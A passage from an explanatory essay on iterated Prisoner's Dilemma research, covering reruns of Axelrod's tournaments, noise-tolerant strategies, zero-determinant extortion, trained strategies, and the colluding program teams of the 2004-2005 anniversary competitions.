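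The second tournament is better evidence because the entrants' Fortran code survives. Knight and colleagues reran it 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally finished third won about 31%. Seven other programs shared the remaining wins. Tit for Tat averaged 2.878 points a round and Borufsen's program 2.861, a gap of less than 3 points over a match of average length.

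Borufsen's program usually behaves like Tit for Tat, but it has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and switches to defection if the opponent seems random or very uncooperative. Most of the other programs finished within three places of their original rank.

Danny Champion's program fell from second to twelfth, the biggest drop among the leaders. It was supposed to become less forgiving when an opponent's cooperation rate fell below 60%. Knight and colleagues found that the surviving code never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one match to the next and make an opponent look more cooperative than it was. They corrected the error for their reruns, but nobody knows whether it affected the 1980 result. If Axelrod ran each match separately, the count would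 have started from zero every time.

Knight and colleagues also examined what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 other strategies from the Axelrod library and added every possible set of one to four to the original 63 programs, making almost 79 million tournaments.

| New entrants | Tournaments | Won by Tit for Tat | Won by Borufsen's program | Won by any original program |
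|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 98.2% |

The 63% measures luck, since it comes from repeating one tournament with different random numbers. The figures in the table show what share of the possible additions would have left Tit for Tat in front, based on scores averaged over 250 repetitions. The 84.7% therefore does not mean that a new entrant would have improved Tit for Tat's chances from 63%. The dip with three new entrants has no obvious explanation.

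These results don't prove that Tit for Tat is a strong program, because even with four additions, 63 of the 67 programs come from the original field. Programs in that field cooperated often, in 75% of their moves on average. The entrants knew that Tit for Tat had won before, and many wrote programs that resembled it or worked well with it. Introducing the research, Knight concludes from Tit for Tat's continued success that the field suited it unusually well, and says that "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake." A larger change to the field supports this view, since Tit for Tat does not win when all 209 strategies enter at once.

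### The game theorists' objection

Some critics doubted that tournaments could single out Tit for Tat. In a 1998 review of Axelrod's second book, *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore points out that the folk theorem had already established in the 1950s that cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game. The harder problem is to explain why a population would reach one equilibrium rather than another. Binmore credits Axelrod with drawing attention to evolution as a possible answer, but not with showing that evolution leads to Tit for Tat.

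Axelrod's main evidence that Tit for Tat does well under other rules was his evolutionary tournament. The economist Bruce Linster repeated it with infinitely long matches and got similar results. Tit for Tat was the most common survivor, but it made up only a little more than a sixth of the final population. The outcome also depended on the starting mix of programs. Axelrod had tried only six alternative mixes, and when Linster varied the mix systematically, Tit for Tat became the most common program only about a quarter of the time.

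Linster also replaced Axelrod's entries with all 26 of the simplest strategies, those that a machine with at most two internal states can play. From many starting mixes, more than half of the final population played Grim, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. The economist James Friedman entered Grim in Axelrod's first tournament, where it came seventh.

Binmore also disputes that evolution favours nice strategies. In 11 of Axelrod's 40 simulations with a genetic algorithm, populations of exploitative strategies thrived. Axelrod expected these strategies to disappear once they ran out of victims. But when Daniel Probst ran many more simulations for much longer, reciprocating strategies did well only at first, and exploitative ones won in the end.

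The simplest strategy of this type is Tat for Tit. It defects until the opponent defects, then cooperates until the opponent defects again. Two copies both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, so in a long match they average almost 3 points a round. When Tat for Tit meets Tit for Tat, they repeat a three-round cycle in which each earns 5, 1 and 0 points in some order, an average of 2. Both strategies therefore do better against their own kind, and in a population of just these two, whichever is clearly more common will take over. Adding unconditional cooperators gives Tat for Tit an advantage, because it can exploit them indefinitely. Someone who only ran a simulation that started with mostly Tit for Tat players would see them win and would not learn that Tat for Tit can also take over.

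Nachbar objected that Axelrod had run the evolutionary tournament with matches of finite length, in which the only equilibrium outcome is constant defection. If every possible strategy had been present at the start, the eventual winners would never have cooperated. Binmore accepts the point but does not think it invalidates Axelrod's results, because none of the 63 programs took advantage of the ending and Linster got much the same results in a version with infinite matches.

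### Did the properties do better than the program?

Axelrod's defenders can drop the claim that Tit for Tat is the best program and still argue that its properties explain success. *Twenty Years on* takes roughly this position. It finds that cooperation evolves under many assumptions and credits conditional cooperators in general. The reruns and re-analyses support the explanation for some of the four properties Axelrod named.

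The figures for niceness are the most impressive, but they depend on how strictly one defines it. Nice programs won 99.7% of the two-stage contests, but this includes the 54.8% won by Tideman and Chieruzzi and by Stein and Rapoport, whose programs Axelrod counted as nice only because the definition ignored the last couple of rounds. Programs that were never the first to defect won just 44.9%. In the second tournament, where nobody knew when a match would end, programs that Axelrod classed as nice won at least 96% of the reruns. Being nice throughout was thus a good policy in a cooperative field when the ending was unknown, but when it was known, the best programs were nice until just before the end.

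The case for retaliation is stronger, and Binmore accepts it for games between two players. In larger groups, someone other than the victim may punish a defector. Knight and colleagues found that the top programs in the second tournament cooperated with each opponent about as often as the opponent cooperated with them, while lower-ranked programs matched their opponents less closely. This fits reciprocity, but it is partly because so many entrants wrote their programs with Tit for Tat in mind.

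Forgiveness did less well. Grim, which never forgives, dominated Linster's two-state populations and finished ahead of Tit for Tat in Knight's 500 repetitions of the rewritten first tournament. But it won only 4.9% of the two-stage contests. Programs never made accidental moves in any of these games, so Grim never ended cooperation because of one.

Clarity has the least support. Borufsen's program, which had two modes and regularly checked on its opponent, was the only serious rival to Tit for Tat in the second tournament. Grofman's, which came first in Knight's repetitions, cooperates with probability 2/7 whenever the two players' last moves differed, which made its rule hard to infer from a few moves. Neither program needed to be clear to do well, and few of their opponents were designed to infer another program's rule.

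## Which strategies win when moves can go wrong and the field is larger?

In every tournament described so far, programs' moves were played as chosen. When errors can occur, Tit for Tat shows its best-known weakness. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, distinguish two kinds of error. In a mis-implementation, a player's move is switched between cooperation and defection, and the switched move determines both payoffs. In a misperception, the player's chosen move determines the payoffs, but the opponent sees the opposite move. Most noisy tournaments use mis-implementation, and the programs in them cannot tell whether an opponent's defection was deliberate.

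### One flipped move

Suppose two Tit for Tat players, A and B, are cooperating when A's move flips to defection. In the next round B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each per round.

While the players take turns defecting, the next error is equally likely to help or hurt. In each round, one player is about to defect and the other is about to cooperate. If an error changes the defection to cooperation, both cooperate and the retaliation ends. If it changes the cooperation to defection, both defect until another error sets them taking turns again.

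The pair is therefore always in one of three modes: joint cooperation, turn-taking or joint defection. A flip of either player's move ends any of these modes, so all three last equally long on average. Joint cooperation and joint defection both lead to turn-taking, which means turn-taking fills half of all rounds and the other two modes fill a quarter each. (Sometimes both moves flip in the same round, but this does not change the proportions.) Each player is the lone defector in half of the turn-taking rounds, so the four outcomes are equally frequent. Each player's long-run average is therefore (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players tossed a coin for every move.

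The amount of noise affects only how quickly the average score falls. If each move has a 1% chance of flipping, the first error comes after about 50 rounds, and two Tit for Tat players average 2.46 points per round over a 200-round match. At 10%, they average 2.27.

Tit for Tat placed lower in tournaments with more noise. *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) reports that it still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misperception. When Christian Donninger reran the second tournament with a 10% chance, it finished sixth of 21. In a 2005 competition with 10% noise, it came 33rd of 165.

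### Ways to recover

The oldest remedy for mistaken moves is generosity. Generous Tit for Tat plays like Tit for Tat but forgives each defection with a small probability, often about 10%, while Tit for Two Tats ignores any single defection. Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout ran a noisy tournament of 13 strategies in 1991. Tit for Tat did rather poorly, and the strategies that did well generally cooperated more than their partners.

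A contrite player that defects by accident doesn't retaliate when its opponent punishes it. But contrition repairs only a player's own errors. If a plain Tit for Tat player defects by accident, a contrite opponent still punishes it, and the two start taking turns defecting, as before.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and changes it otherwise. Suppose two such players, A and B, are cooperating when an error turns A's move into a defection. A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (Kraines and Kraines, 1993) studied a family of such strategies that adjust their behaviour through reward and punishment, and found that cooperation evolved against a wide variety of opponents.

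The table compares these remedies under the usual payoffs. The second column starts from the round in which A's move flips, and D/C means that A defects and B cooperates.

| Strategy | Moves against a copy after one flip | Average against a copy, 1% noise | Average against Always Defect, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | D/C, C/D, D/C, C/D and so on | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous Tit for Tat, forgives 1 in 10 | Like Tit for Tat until one forgives | 2.91 | 0.9 |
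| Generous Tit for Tat, forgives 1 in 3 | Like Tit for Tat until one forgives | 2.97 | 0.67 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | D/C, D/D, C/C | 2.95 | 0.5 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | D/C, C/D, C/C | 2.98 | 1 |
| Tit for Two Tats | D/C, C/C | 2.99 | 1 |

Any of the remedies recovers most of the lost points when both players use it. They differ more in how many points they lose to hostile opponents. Against Always Defect, Win-Stay Lose-Shift cooperates every other round, giving its opponent 5 points each time. Tit for Two Tats loses little to Always Defect, but a program that defects every other round can exploit it, as Tester did in Axelrod's second tournament. In the 2005 competition, Tit for Two Tats came 30th, only three places above Tit for Tat.

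The best strategy therefore depends on the field. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Win-Stay Lose-Shift through tournaments, an ecological simulation and theoretical analysis. Generous Tit for Tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite Tit for Tat restored cooperation even more effectively. This makes sense because a generous player can forgive errors that its opponent would never repair, while a contrite player relies on opponents to correct their own. Contrition also requires players to know when their own moves have gone wrong, which the 2005 competition did not tell them.

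### Working out what the opponent meant

A more ambitious remedy is to infer whether a defection was an accident. Au and Nau took the idea from a story in Axelrod's later work about the First World War trenches. During a quiet spell, a salvo landed near some British soldiers, and a German climbed onto the parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. The British could believe him because his apology fitted how the German infantry had behaved before.

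The Derived Belief Strategy, which Au and Nau wrote for the 2005 competition, applies the same test to a program's moves. It keeps a simple model of the opponent, usually one rule for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. One rule might predict that the opponent always cooperates after joint cooperation. If the opponent then defects instead, the strategy treats the move as a likely accident and keeps the rule. If the same contradiction occurs several times in a short period, it treats the opponent as having changed and replaces the certain prediction with a probability. In each round, it searches possible sequences of future moves and picks the move that scores best against the model.

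The strategy loses a few points through this delay when an opponent really has turned hostile. Au and Nau thought the delay was worthwhile because, in their experience, cooperation is hard to restore once both sides are defecting. They entered nine versions of the strategy, and seven finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs that collected points from teams of helpers.

The strategy works because many programs follow fixed rules. Au and Nau credit their success partly to the clarity that Axelrod recommended, although it was their opponents' clear behaviour that helped. Against an opponent that often moves at random, the strategy would have few firm predictions to check.

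### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 the physicist Freeman Dyson and the computer scientist William Press published a discovery that seemed to threaten the case for cooperation more directly than noise did. Press and Dyson (2012) recount in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* that the discovery began with a search program that kept crashing. The program was written on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, and it crashed where this was false.

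Press and Dyson considered strategies that depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one after each possible outcome. When two of these strategies meet, the four probabilities on each side determine how often each outcome occurs in the long run. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains the central step. Any weighted sum of the players' long-run scores is proportional to a determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. One column of the table depends only on player X's strategy. If X chooses its probabilities so that this column is proportional to the column of payoffs, the determinant is zero whatever the other player, Y, does. X has then forced the relation

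αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0,

where s_X and s_Y are the two players' average scores and α, β and γ are constants that X has chosen. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies. Not every choice of constants works, because the probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. X cannot fix its own score, for instance, but it can fix Y's at any level from 1 to 3 under the usual payoffs.

A player X using an extortionate strategy against Y enforces s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1), where s_X and s_Y are their average scores per round and χ is greater than 1. Joint defection gives each player 1 point, so X's gain over joint defection is always χ times Y's. One such strategy, with χ = 2, cooperates with probability 7/9 after joint cooperation and 2/3 after defecting alone, and otherwise defects. Against Always Cooperate, it cooperates in three quarters of the rounds and averages 3.5 points to its opponent's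 2.25. Y can hold both scores to 1 by always defecting, but any change that raises Y's score raises X's by twice as much. A player who adjusts its strategy only to improve its own score will therefore end up cooperating fully with the extortioner.

Tit for Tat is the limiting case with χ = 1, which makes the two long-run scores equal. When it meets an extortioner, the scores must satisfy both strategies' relations, so each player averages 1. Two extortioners also hold each other to 1. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, who study evolutionary game theory, made this point in response to Press and Dyson. It matters because a successful strategy in a population meets more and more copies of itself.

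A generous zero-determinant strategy instead uses the payoff for joint cooperation, 3 points, as its baseline. It enforces 3 − s_X = χ(3 − s_Y), so whenever Y falls short of 3 points, X falls short by χ times as much. One version, with χ = 2, always cooperates after joint cooperation and after defecting alone. It cooperates with probability 1/8 after the opponent has defected alone and 1/4 after joint defection. These rules closely resemble those of Generous Tit for Tat.

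Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, then biologists at the University of Pennsylvania, entered an extortionate strategy, Extort-2, and a generous one, ZDGTFT-2, in a small tournament in 2012. Extort-2 won more matches than any strategy except Always Defect, but finished second to last on total points, ahead of only Always Defect. ZDGTFT-2 scored about one percentage point more than Generous Tit for Tat, which scored about five more than Tit for Tat. The Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments* notes that the published account leaves details of the tournament and its programs unclear, so others cannot repeat it exactly.

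Much the same reversal between points and wins occurred in Axelrod's first tournament, where Joss beat nearly everyone and finished twelfth. Shulman concludes that extortion can beat Tit for Tat only if the aim changes from collecting points to winning matches. Stewart and Plotkin report in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) that generous strategies replaced extortionate ones in large evolving populations, even though extortion did very well in single contests.

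In 2025 Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to the field from Axelrod's second tournament.

| Strategy | Rank | Average score per round | Share of moves that were cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDGTFT-2 | 1 | 2.834 | 92.6% |
| Borufsen's program | 2 | 2.825 | 90.3% |
| Generous Tit for Tat, forgives 1 in 3 | 3 | 2.819 | 94.1% |
| Tit for Tat | 4 | 2.812 | 88.8% |

The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking. Generosity thus gave a small advantage even without noise, in a field that still cooperated in about 73% of its moves. Only 0.022 points a round separated first place from fourth.

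### Programs trained to win

People wrote all of Axelrod's entries by hand. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues used a computer to search for strategies instead. They started with general templates and used evolutionary algorithms, or a related method called particle swarm optimisation, to find the settings that scored highest against more than 170 opponents from the Axelrod software library.

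One template was a table that gave a move for each of the 64 combinations of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Others included small neural networks, which took in 17 facts about the match, such as the round number and each player's total defections, and machines with up to 16 internal states.

Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds a match and no noise. The eleven highest-scoring strategies had all been trained, and Tit for Tat never came first. The top three never defected first and cooperated fully with other strong programs, but they exploited weaker ones. They did not beat many opponents head-to-head. The winner, the 64-entry table, outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents in their matches, while Extort-2 outscored about 146 but did not finish in the top fifteen on points.

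The trained programs had an advantage because they had trained against many of the opponents they then faced. Noise also changed the ranking. When each move had a 5% chance of being flipped, the Derived Belief Strategy won with an average of 2.573 points, followed by two programs trained under noise. The best program trained without noise averaged 2.410.

### Axelrod's entrants in a field of 272

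Knight and colleagues combined the library's strategies with all 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament. In this field of 272, trained programs took 11 of the top 16 places, including the first two. Borufsen's program did best among those from Axelrod's tournament, finishing 16th with 2.735 points a round. The winner scored 2.802.

Hand-written programs also did well. Omega Tit for Tat, which detects cycles of alternating defection and breaks them, came third. Two versions of Gradual, which answers each new defection with a longer run of punishment and then cooperates twice to make peace, came 9th and 14th. Even in a field this large, the choice of entrants affected the ranking. Omega Tit for Tat had been only 12th among the library's own strategies, before Axelrod's entrants were added.

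Noise helped some of the old programs. The best of Axelrod's entrants came fifth in the large field with 1% noise and third with 5%. Knight and colleagues suggest that some entries were too elaborate for the cooperative tournament of 1980 but could use their extra logic when errors occurred. The rankings fit this explanation, although nobody has tested it by removing that logic.

Knight and colleagues also ran Axelrod's original field with 1% noise. Cooperation fell from 75% of moves to 65%, and many programs from the middle of the ranking moved to the top. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time and Tit for Tat 70%. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but stayed ahead of Tit for Tat. These results are a little unfair to the entrants, because many of them would probably have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

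The winner's low cooperation rate seems to conflict with the 1991 tournament, where successful strategies cooperated more than their partners. Differences between the fields may partly explain this. Axelrod's field contained many programs that kept defecting long after an accidental defection, and continuing to cooperate with them would have lowered a program's score. A program can also forgive isolated defections and still cooperate less than average overall if it stops cooperating with opponents that keep defecting.

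### Advice drawn from 45,600 tournaments

Axelrod based his advice on two tournaments with similar rules. For *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper generated about 45,600 tournaments from 195 strategies in the Axelrod library. They repeatedly drew a random group of between 3 and 195 strategies and ran four tournaments with each group: one with matches of fixed length, one with noise, one in which each round might be the last, and one with both noise and an uncertain ending. They ranked strategies by score and recorded how often each one cooperated after each outcome.

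The results depended heavily on the ranges from which the random settings were drawn. An earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), let the chance of a flipped move take any value from 0 to 1. In about half of its noisy tournaments, programs therefore made the opposite of their chosen move more than half the time, and the top-ranked strategies owed their places to those tournaments. The 2024 version limits the main analysis to noise of at most 10%, and its top fifteen for noisy tournaments shares no strategy with the earlier list. The Derived Belief Strategy now ranks first, having won at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered.

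No strategy came first in more than one type of tournament. The best all-rounder was a 16-state machine trained with 5% noise, which ranked in the top four in every type. Tit for Tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking in tournaments with fixed match lengths and no noise. Glynatsi and colleagues then looked for properties that successful strategies shared.

| Axelrod's advice | Glynatsi and colleagues' version |
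|---|---|
| Don't be envious | Be a little envious |
| Don't be the first to defect | Be nice if there is no noise or matches are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Reciprocate, but retaliate readily in short matches and be generous under noise |
| Don't be too clever | Being clever is fine |
| No equivalent | Adapt to the environment, including how much others cooperate |

Niceness still works, but only under some conditions, and Axelrod also warned against it when players are unlikely to meet again. In the earlier version of the study, matches in tournaments with an uncertain ending could have any chance up to 100% of ending after each round, and Always Defect ranked second among all 195 strategies in those tournaments. When that chance was at most 10%, trained programs and retaliatory ones took the top places.

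The evidence for generosity is weaker than the advice suggests. Winners of noisy tournaments often cooperated about half the time after an opponent had exploited them, far more than Tit for Tat would. Across all strategies, however, more forgiving ones tended to rank worse in every type of tournament. In matches of fixed length, this correlation was stronger with noise (0.34) than without it (0.23), although the correlation under noise weakened once Glynatsi and colleagues accounted for the strategies' other features. Moderate forgiveness looks useful under noise, but these results give little support for forgiving as much as possible.

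The disagreement with Axelrod about envy is partly about words. Axelrod warned against judging success by comparing scores with the opponent. Glynatsi and colleagues call a strategy envious if it tries to take more than its opponent, and they measure this partly by how closely its behaviour resembles a zero-determinant strategy. That measure is loose, because Tit for Tat is a limiting case of those strategies and never aims for a larger share. Better evidence comes from the earlier 176-program tournament, where the top programs exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones. They still lost or drew most of their matches, so they were not trying to outscore everyone. Ordinary extortionate strategies do worse, probably because they make the same demand of every opponent and cannot return to full cooperation with those that refuse.

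The advice against cleverness holds up worst. Trained programs took ten of the top fifteen places in the tournaments without noise and with fixed match lengths, though they had the advantage of familiar opponents. Not all ten were complicated. One remembers only the previous round and consists of four probabilities, and its cleverness lies in the search that found them. It always cooperates after joint cooperation and never after defecting alone. It cooperates 52% of the time after the opponent has exploited it and 12% of the time after joint defection.

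The advice to adapt is based on the finding that, in most types of tournament, the typical winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant. Glynatsi and colleagues think this may explain Tit for Tat's early success, since copying opponents keeps its cooperation rate close to theirs, while Tit for Two Tats tolerates too many defections. The finding is harder to use as a rule for playing, because a program has information only about its own matches. It can't calculate the average for the whole field, so it has to respond to each opponent separately. Two programs with the same overall cooperation rate can also behave very differently, since one may cooperate with reliable partners and the other with opponents that exploit it.

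## What happens when one entrant can submit many programs?

Each person in Axelrod's tournaments entered one program, which had to collect its own points. An entrant with many programs can have most of them give points to one chosen program. Several entrants did this in the competitions that Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised in 2004 and 2005 to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. The organisers let people enter more than one program, said in the call for entries that programs could work together, and added noise in some leagues.

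Of the 223 programs in the 2004 tournament, 112 came from the University of Southampton in England, entered as four teams of 28. The winners, Rogers, Dash and colleagues, describe their method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007). In the league without noise, Southampton programs took the top three places with between 110,511 and 117,057 points, while the best program from anyone else, Grim, scored 100,611. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich say Grim did well partly because it stops cooperating after a single defection, and half the field was defecting against outsiders. Their own program, Omega Tit for Tat, kept trying to restore cooperation and finished seven points behind Grim.

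In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. By then other entrants had copied the idea, and leaders of different teams took three of the top four places in the league without noise. Southampton won the noisy league again, scoring 5% more than the runner-up.

### How the Southampton teams worked

Each team had one leader, which was meant to win, and the rest were followers. The programs could not communicate outside the game, so they used their first moves as passwords. Leaders had one fixed sequence of cooperations and defections and followers had another, which they played at the start of every match whatever the opponent did. They then compared the opponent's opening moves with the two passwords.

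Once a follower recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, so the leader earned 5 points a round and the follower nothing. Two followers cooperated with each other unconditionally, so an accidental defection never started a series of reprisals. A follower that recognised neither password defected from then on, holding most outsiders to about 1 point a round. When a leader met an outsider, it cooperated twice to repair any damage done by its opening moves and then played Tit for Tat.

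Followers also checked for impostors. If an apparent teammate stopped behaving as expected, even after allowing for some noise, the follower began to defect. An outsider could still have exploited followers by playing the leader's password, but it met each program only once, so it had little chance to learn the sequence.

A leader needs few followers. It scores 5 points a round against each one, 4 more than an outsider scores. Suppose the leader averages 0.1 points a round less than the best outsider against the rest of the field. By Slany and Kienreich's formula, one follower for every 40 other opponents is enough to make up that deficit, if recognition is perfect and there are no rival teams.

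Rogers and colleagues tested small teams against 18 well-known strategies, running 500 tournaments for each team size and noise level. The table shows how often a member of the team won.

| Team members | Share of the field | Wins without noise | Wins with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 48% |
| 3 | 14% | 36% | 86% |
| 4 | 18% | 83% | 92% |
| 5 | 22% | 90% | 96% |

The paper concludes that a team can typically succeed with less than 15% of the field. The table supports this under noise, but without noise a team of three usually lost. Noise helped the teams because it damaged cooperation among the other programs more than recognition between teammates. Southampton's 2005 result fits the 15% figure, since its 20 programs made up 12% of the noisy league.

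### Choosing a password

If a password is too short, outsiders will often play it by chance. A long one uses up rounds in which the leader could have exploited its followers. Any defections in the password can also spoil the leader's matches against outsiders, and Grim will respond by defecting for the rest of the match. Without noise, the best length was about seven moves, regardless of the size of the team or the field.

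Noise favours shorter passwords, because one flipped move by either player prevents recognition. If each move has a 10% chance of flipping, the probability that two teammates both play a password of L moves correctly is 0.9²ᴸ. This is 53% for three moves, the best length at that noise level, and 23% for seven.

Rogers and colleagues realised that engineers had already solved this problem for messages sent over unreliable channels. An error-correcting code replaces a short message with a longer one, so that the receiver can recover the original even if a few symbols are wrong. The table compares the options at 10% noise.

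| Password | Moves needed | Outsider matches neither password | Teammates recognise each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves, no correction | 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 7 moves, no correction | 7 | 98% | 23% |
| Hamming code, corrects 1 error | 7 | 88% | 72% |
| BCH code, corrects 3 errors | 15 | 94% | 89% |

The 15-move code worked best despite its length. A team of five using it did almost as well under noise as the best uncorrected password did without noise. Southampton used the 7-move code in 2004 and the 15-move code in 2005. Slany and Kienreich's team had no error correction, and its leader won the 2005 league without noise but did not make the top 25 in the noisy one.

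In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Au (2006), a rival entrant, measured how much the followers contributed to Southampton's 2005 win. Au identified three teams, each with a leader and 19 followers, among the 165 programs in the noisy league, then recalculated the averages without the matches against some of the followers. Removing one more follower from each team raised the average of the best version of Au's Derived Belief Strategy by about 3.9 points a match, and that of Southampton's leader by 0.33. With nine followers removed from each team, Au's program came first.

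Au had also entered 20 programs, but not as a leader and followers. Leaving most of them out lowered the scores of most other entrants, which suggests that Au's programs had been cooperating with them. Entering many programs is therefore not always collusion, although one author's programs can affect other entrants' scores even when they act independently.

### Clones, false names and the limits of detection

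Slany and Kienreich named their main team CosaNostra, with a Godfather as leader and Hitmen as followers. The Godfather and a Hitman identified each other by repeating a short exchange of moves throughout the match, rather than by a single password. Two of the Godfather's moves set the wait before the next exchange, from 8 to 26 rounds. An outsider that matched the first exchange by luck would soon fail a later one and lose the Hitman's cooperation.

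Another of their 2004 entries consisted of an Emperor and 11,110 numbered clones. The organisers admitted only one clone. Slany and Kienreich estimated that just 100 more followers would have raised the Godfather's score from 96,291 points to 196,291, while Southampton's best program scored 137,057. The estimate ignores the points programs lose while recognising each other, but it shows how little the ranking would have depended on skill if entries had been unlimited.

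They entered a third team under the name of an invented Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu, and put deliberate mistakes in the email to make it look authentic. The organisers apparently did not notice. In 2005 the leader of this team came fifth in the league without noise.

Slany and Kienreich also proved that no general method can detect collusion in every case, where collusion means that one program defects for a given stretch of moves while the other cooperates. Their proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop running. Any program can be changed so that it begins to collude at the point where it would have stopped. A method that could always detect collusion could therefore also determine whether the original program stops, which would contradict Turing's result.

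The proof is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. Tournament programs must move within a reasonable time and matches end, so an organiser can run any pair and look at the moves. Judging whether a suspicious pattern is deliberate is harder. By Slany and Kienreich's definition, even Always Defect and Always Cooperate collude.

Slany and Kienreich suspected a hidden team in a 2005 league that allowed only one program per entrant, because two programs near the bottom kept cooperating with the winner while it defected. But the same two programs also gave points to Omega Tit for Tat, which the researchers knew was not part of any team. They eventually decided that the pattern was most likely an accident. The winner and Omega Tit for Tat both tried to restore cooperation after it broke down, and their attempts had probably triggered the other two programs' generous behaviour.

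### Was it cheating?

Southampton was open about its method. The university's announcement, Lewis (2004), *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, opens by describing a solution that lets agents collude instead of competing. The rules allowed this, so the charge of cheating against Southampton is weak. The Ionescu entry is harder to defend because its submitter deceived the organisers about who had written it.

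The computer scientist Ed Felten made a better objection in the blog post *Tit for Tat* (2004). The average Southampton program had apparently scored less than Tit for Tat, because the leaders gained less than the followers gave up. An entrant who wanted the highest team total would therefore have done better to submit copies of Tit for Tat, which cooperate with one another without a password. Felten concluded that Southampton had found a clever way to exploit a winner-take-all rule, but that its method had little theoretical significance.

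Simple arithmetic supports Felten when there is no noise. Suppose m programs in a field of n cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else, while the others all reciprocate. Ignoring the opening moves, each group member earns a total of 3m + (n − m) points a round, and each outsider earns 3(n − m) + m. Group members do better only if they make up more than half the field. Adding a leader helps the leader, which gains 2 points a round in its match against each follower, but the follower loses 3.

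Readers of Bertram's post *Iterated PD* (2004) had a similar argument. One commenter compared the followers to soldiers and religious martyrs, and noted that in many real situations the rewards also go mainly to whoever comes first. Patri Friedman replied that soldiers and martyrs take significant resources to produce, whereas extra entries take none. Both points are reasonable. The tournament showed that a group can put one member on top, but the followers could be programmed to lose because the rules let one entrant submit them all.

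Felten said a team would be more impressive if its members averaged more than they would have by all playing Tit for Tat. Rogers and colleagues later reported something close to this. In their test field with 10% noise, a team of five averaged 2.35 points a round, while the best outsider averaged 2.22. Five Tit for Tat programs in the same field would have averaged about 2.25, judging by how Tit for Tat scores against the other strategies and against itself. The followers cooperated with one another unconditionally, so errors did not set off the retaliation they would have caused among Tit for Tat players.

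However, the choice of opponents made this easier. Five of the 18 strategies ignored the opponent's moves and cooperated at least some of the time, so a program lost few points by defecting against outsiders. Even without a team, Always Defect scored slightly more than Tit for Tat in this field under noise (2.28 to 2.25), though far less without noise (2.18 to 2.65). The actual 2005 competition provides some support. Au found that a typical follower from each of the other two teams earned low scores in most of its matches, but a Southampton follower did not. One likely reason is that, according to their published code, CosaNostra's Hitmen did not recognise one another and defected.

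### Would followers survive evolution?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) that teams whose followers get nothing from their leader would be unstable outside a tournament. A mutant follower could use the password to recognise the leader, defect against it and play Tit for Tat with everyone else. It would outscore the loyal followers and replace them, and the leader would then lose its advantage. Shalizi considered an exception for relatives, like sterile worker insects that help their mother reproduce. But the payoffs would then have to include the benefit to relatives, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

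Other researchers had proposed eliminating low-scoring programs, expecting this to remove a team's followers and leave its leader without support. This had worked moderately well in tournaments without noise. Rogers and colleagues found that with 10% noise, a team of five still won 94% of evolutionary tournaments, compared with 96% of round-robins. If the organiser repeatedly removed the program with the lowest cumulative score, teams of three or more always won. Removing the lowest scorer of the latest round instead reduced the five-member team's wins to 55%, partly because luck then mattered more.

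The followers survived because they scored well enough under noise. But none of these tests allowed a disloyal follower to appear, so they do not answer Shalizi's argument. Rogers and colleagues left for future work the question of how teammates might exploit one another.

### The Darwin Game

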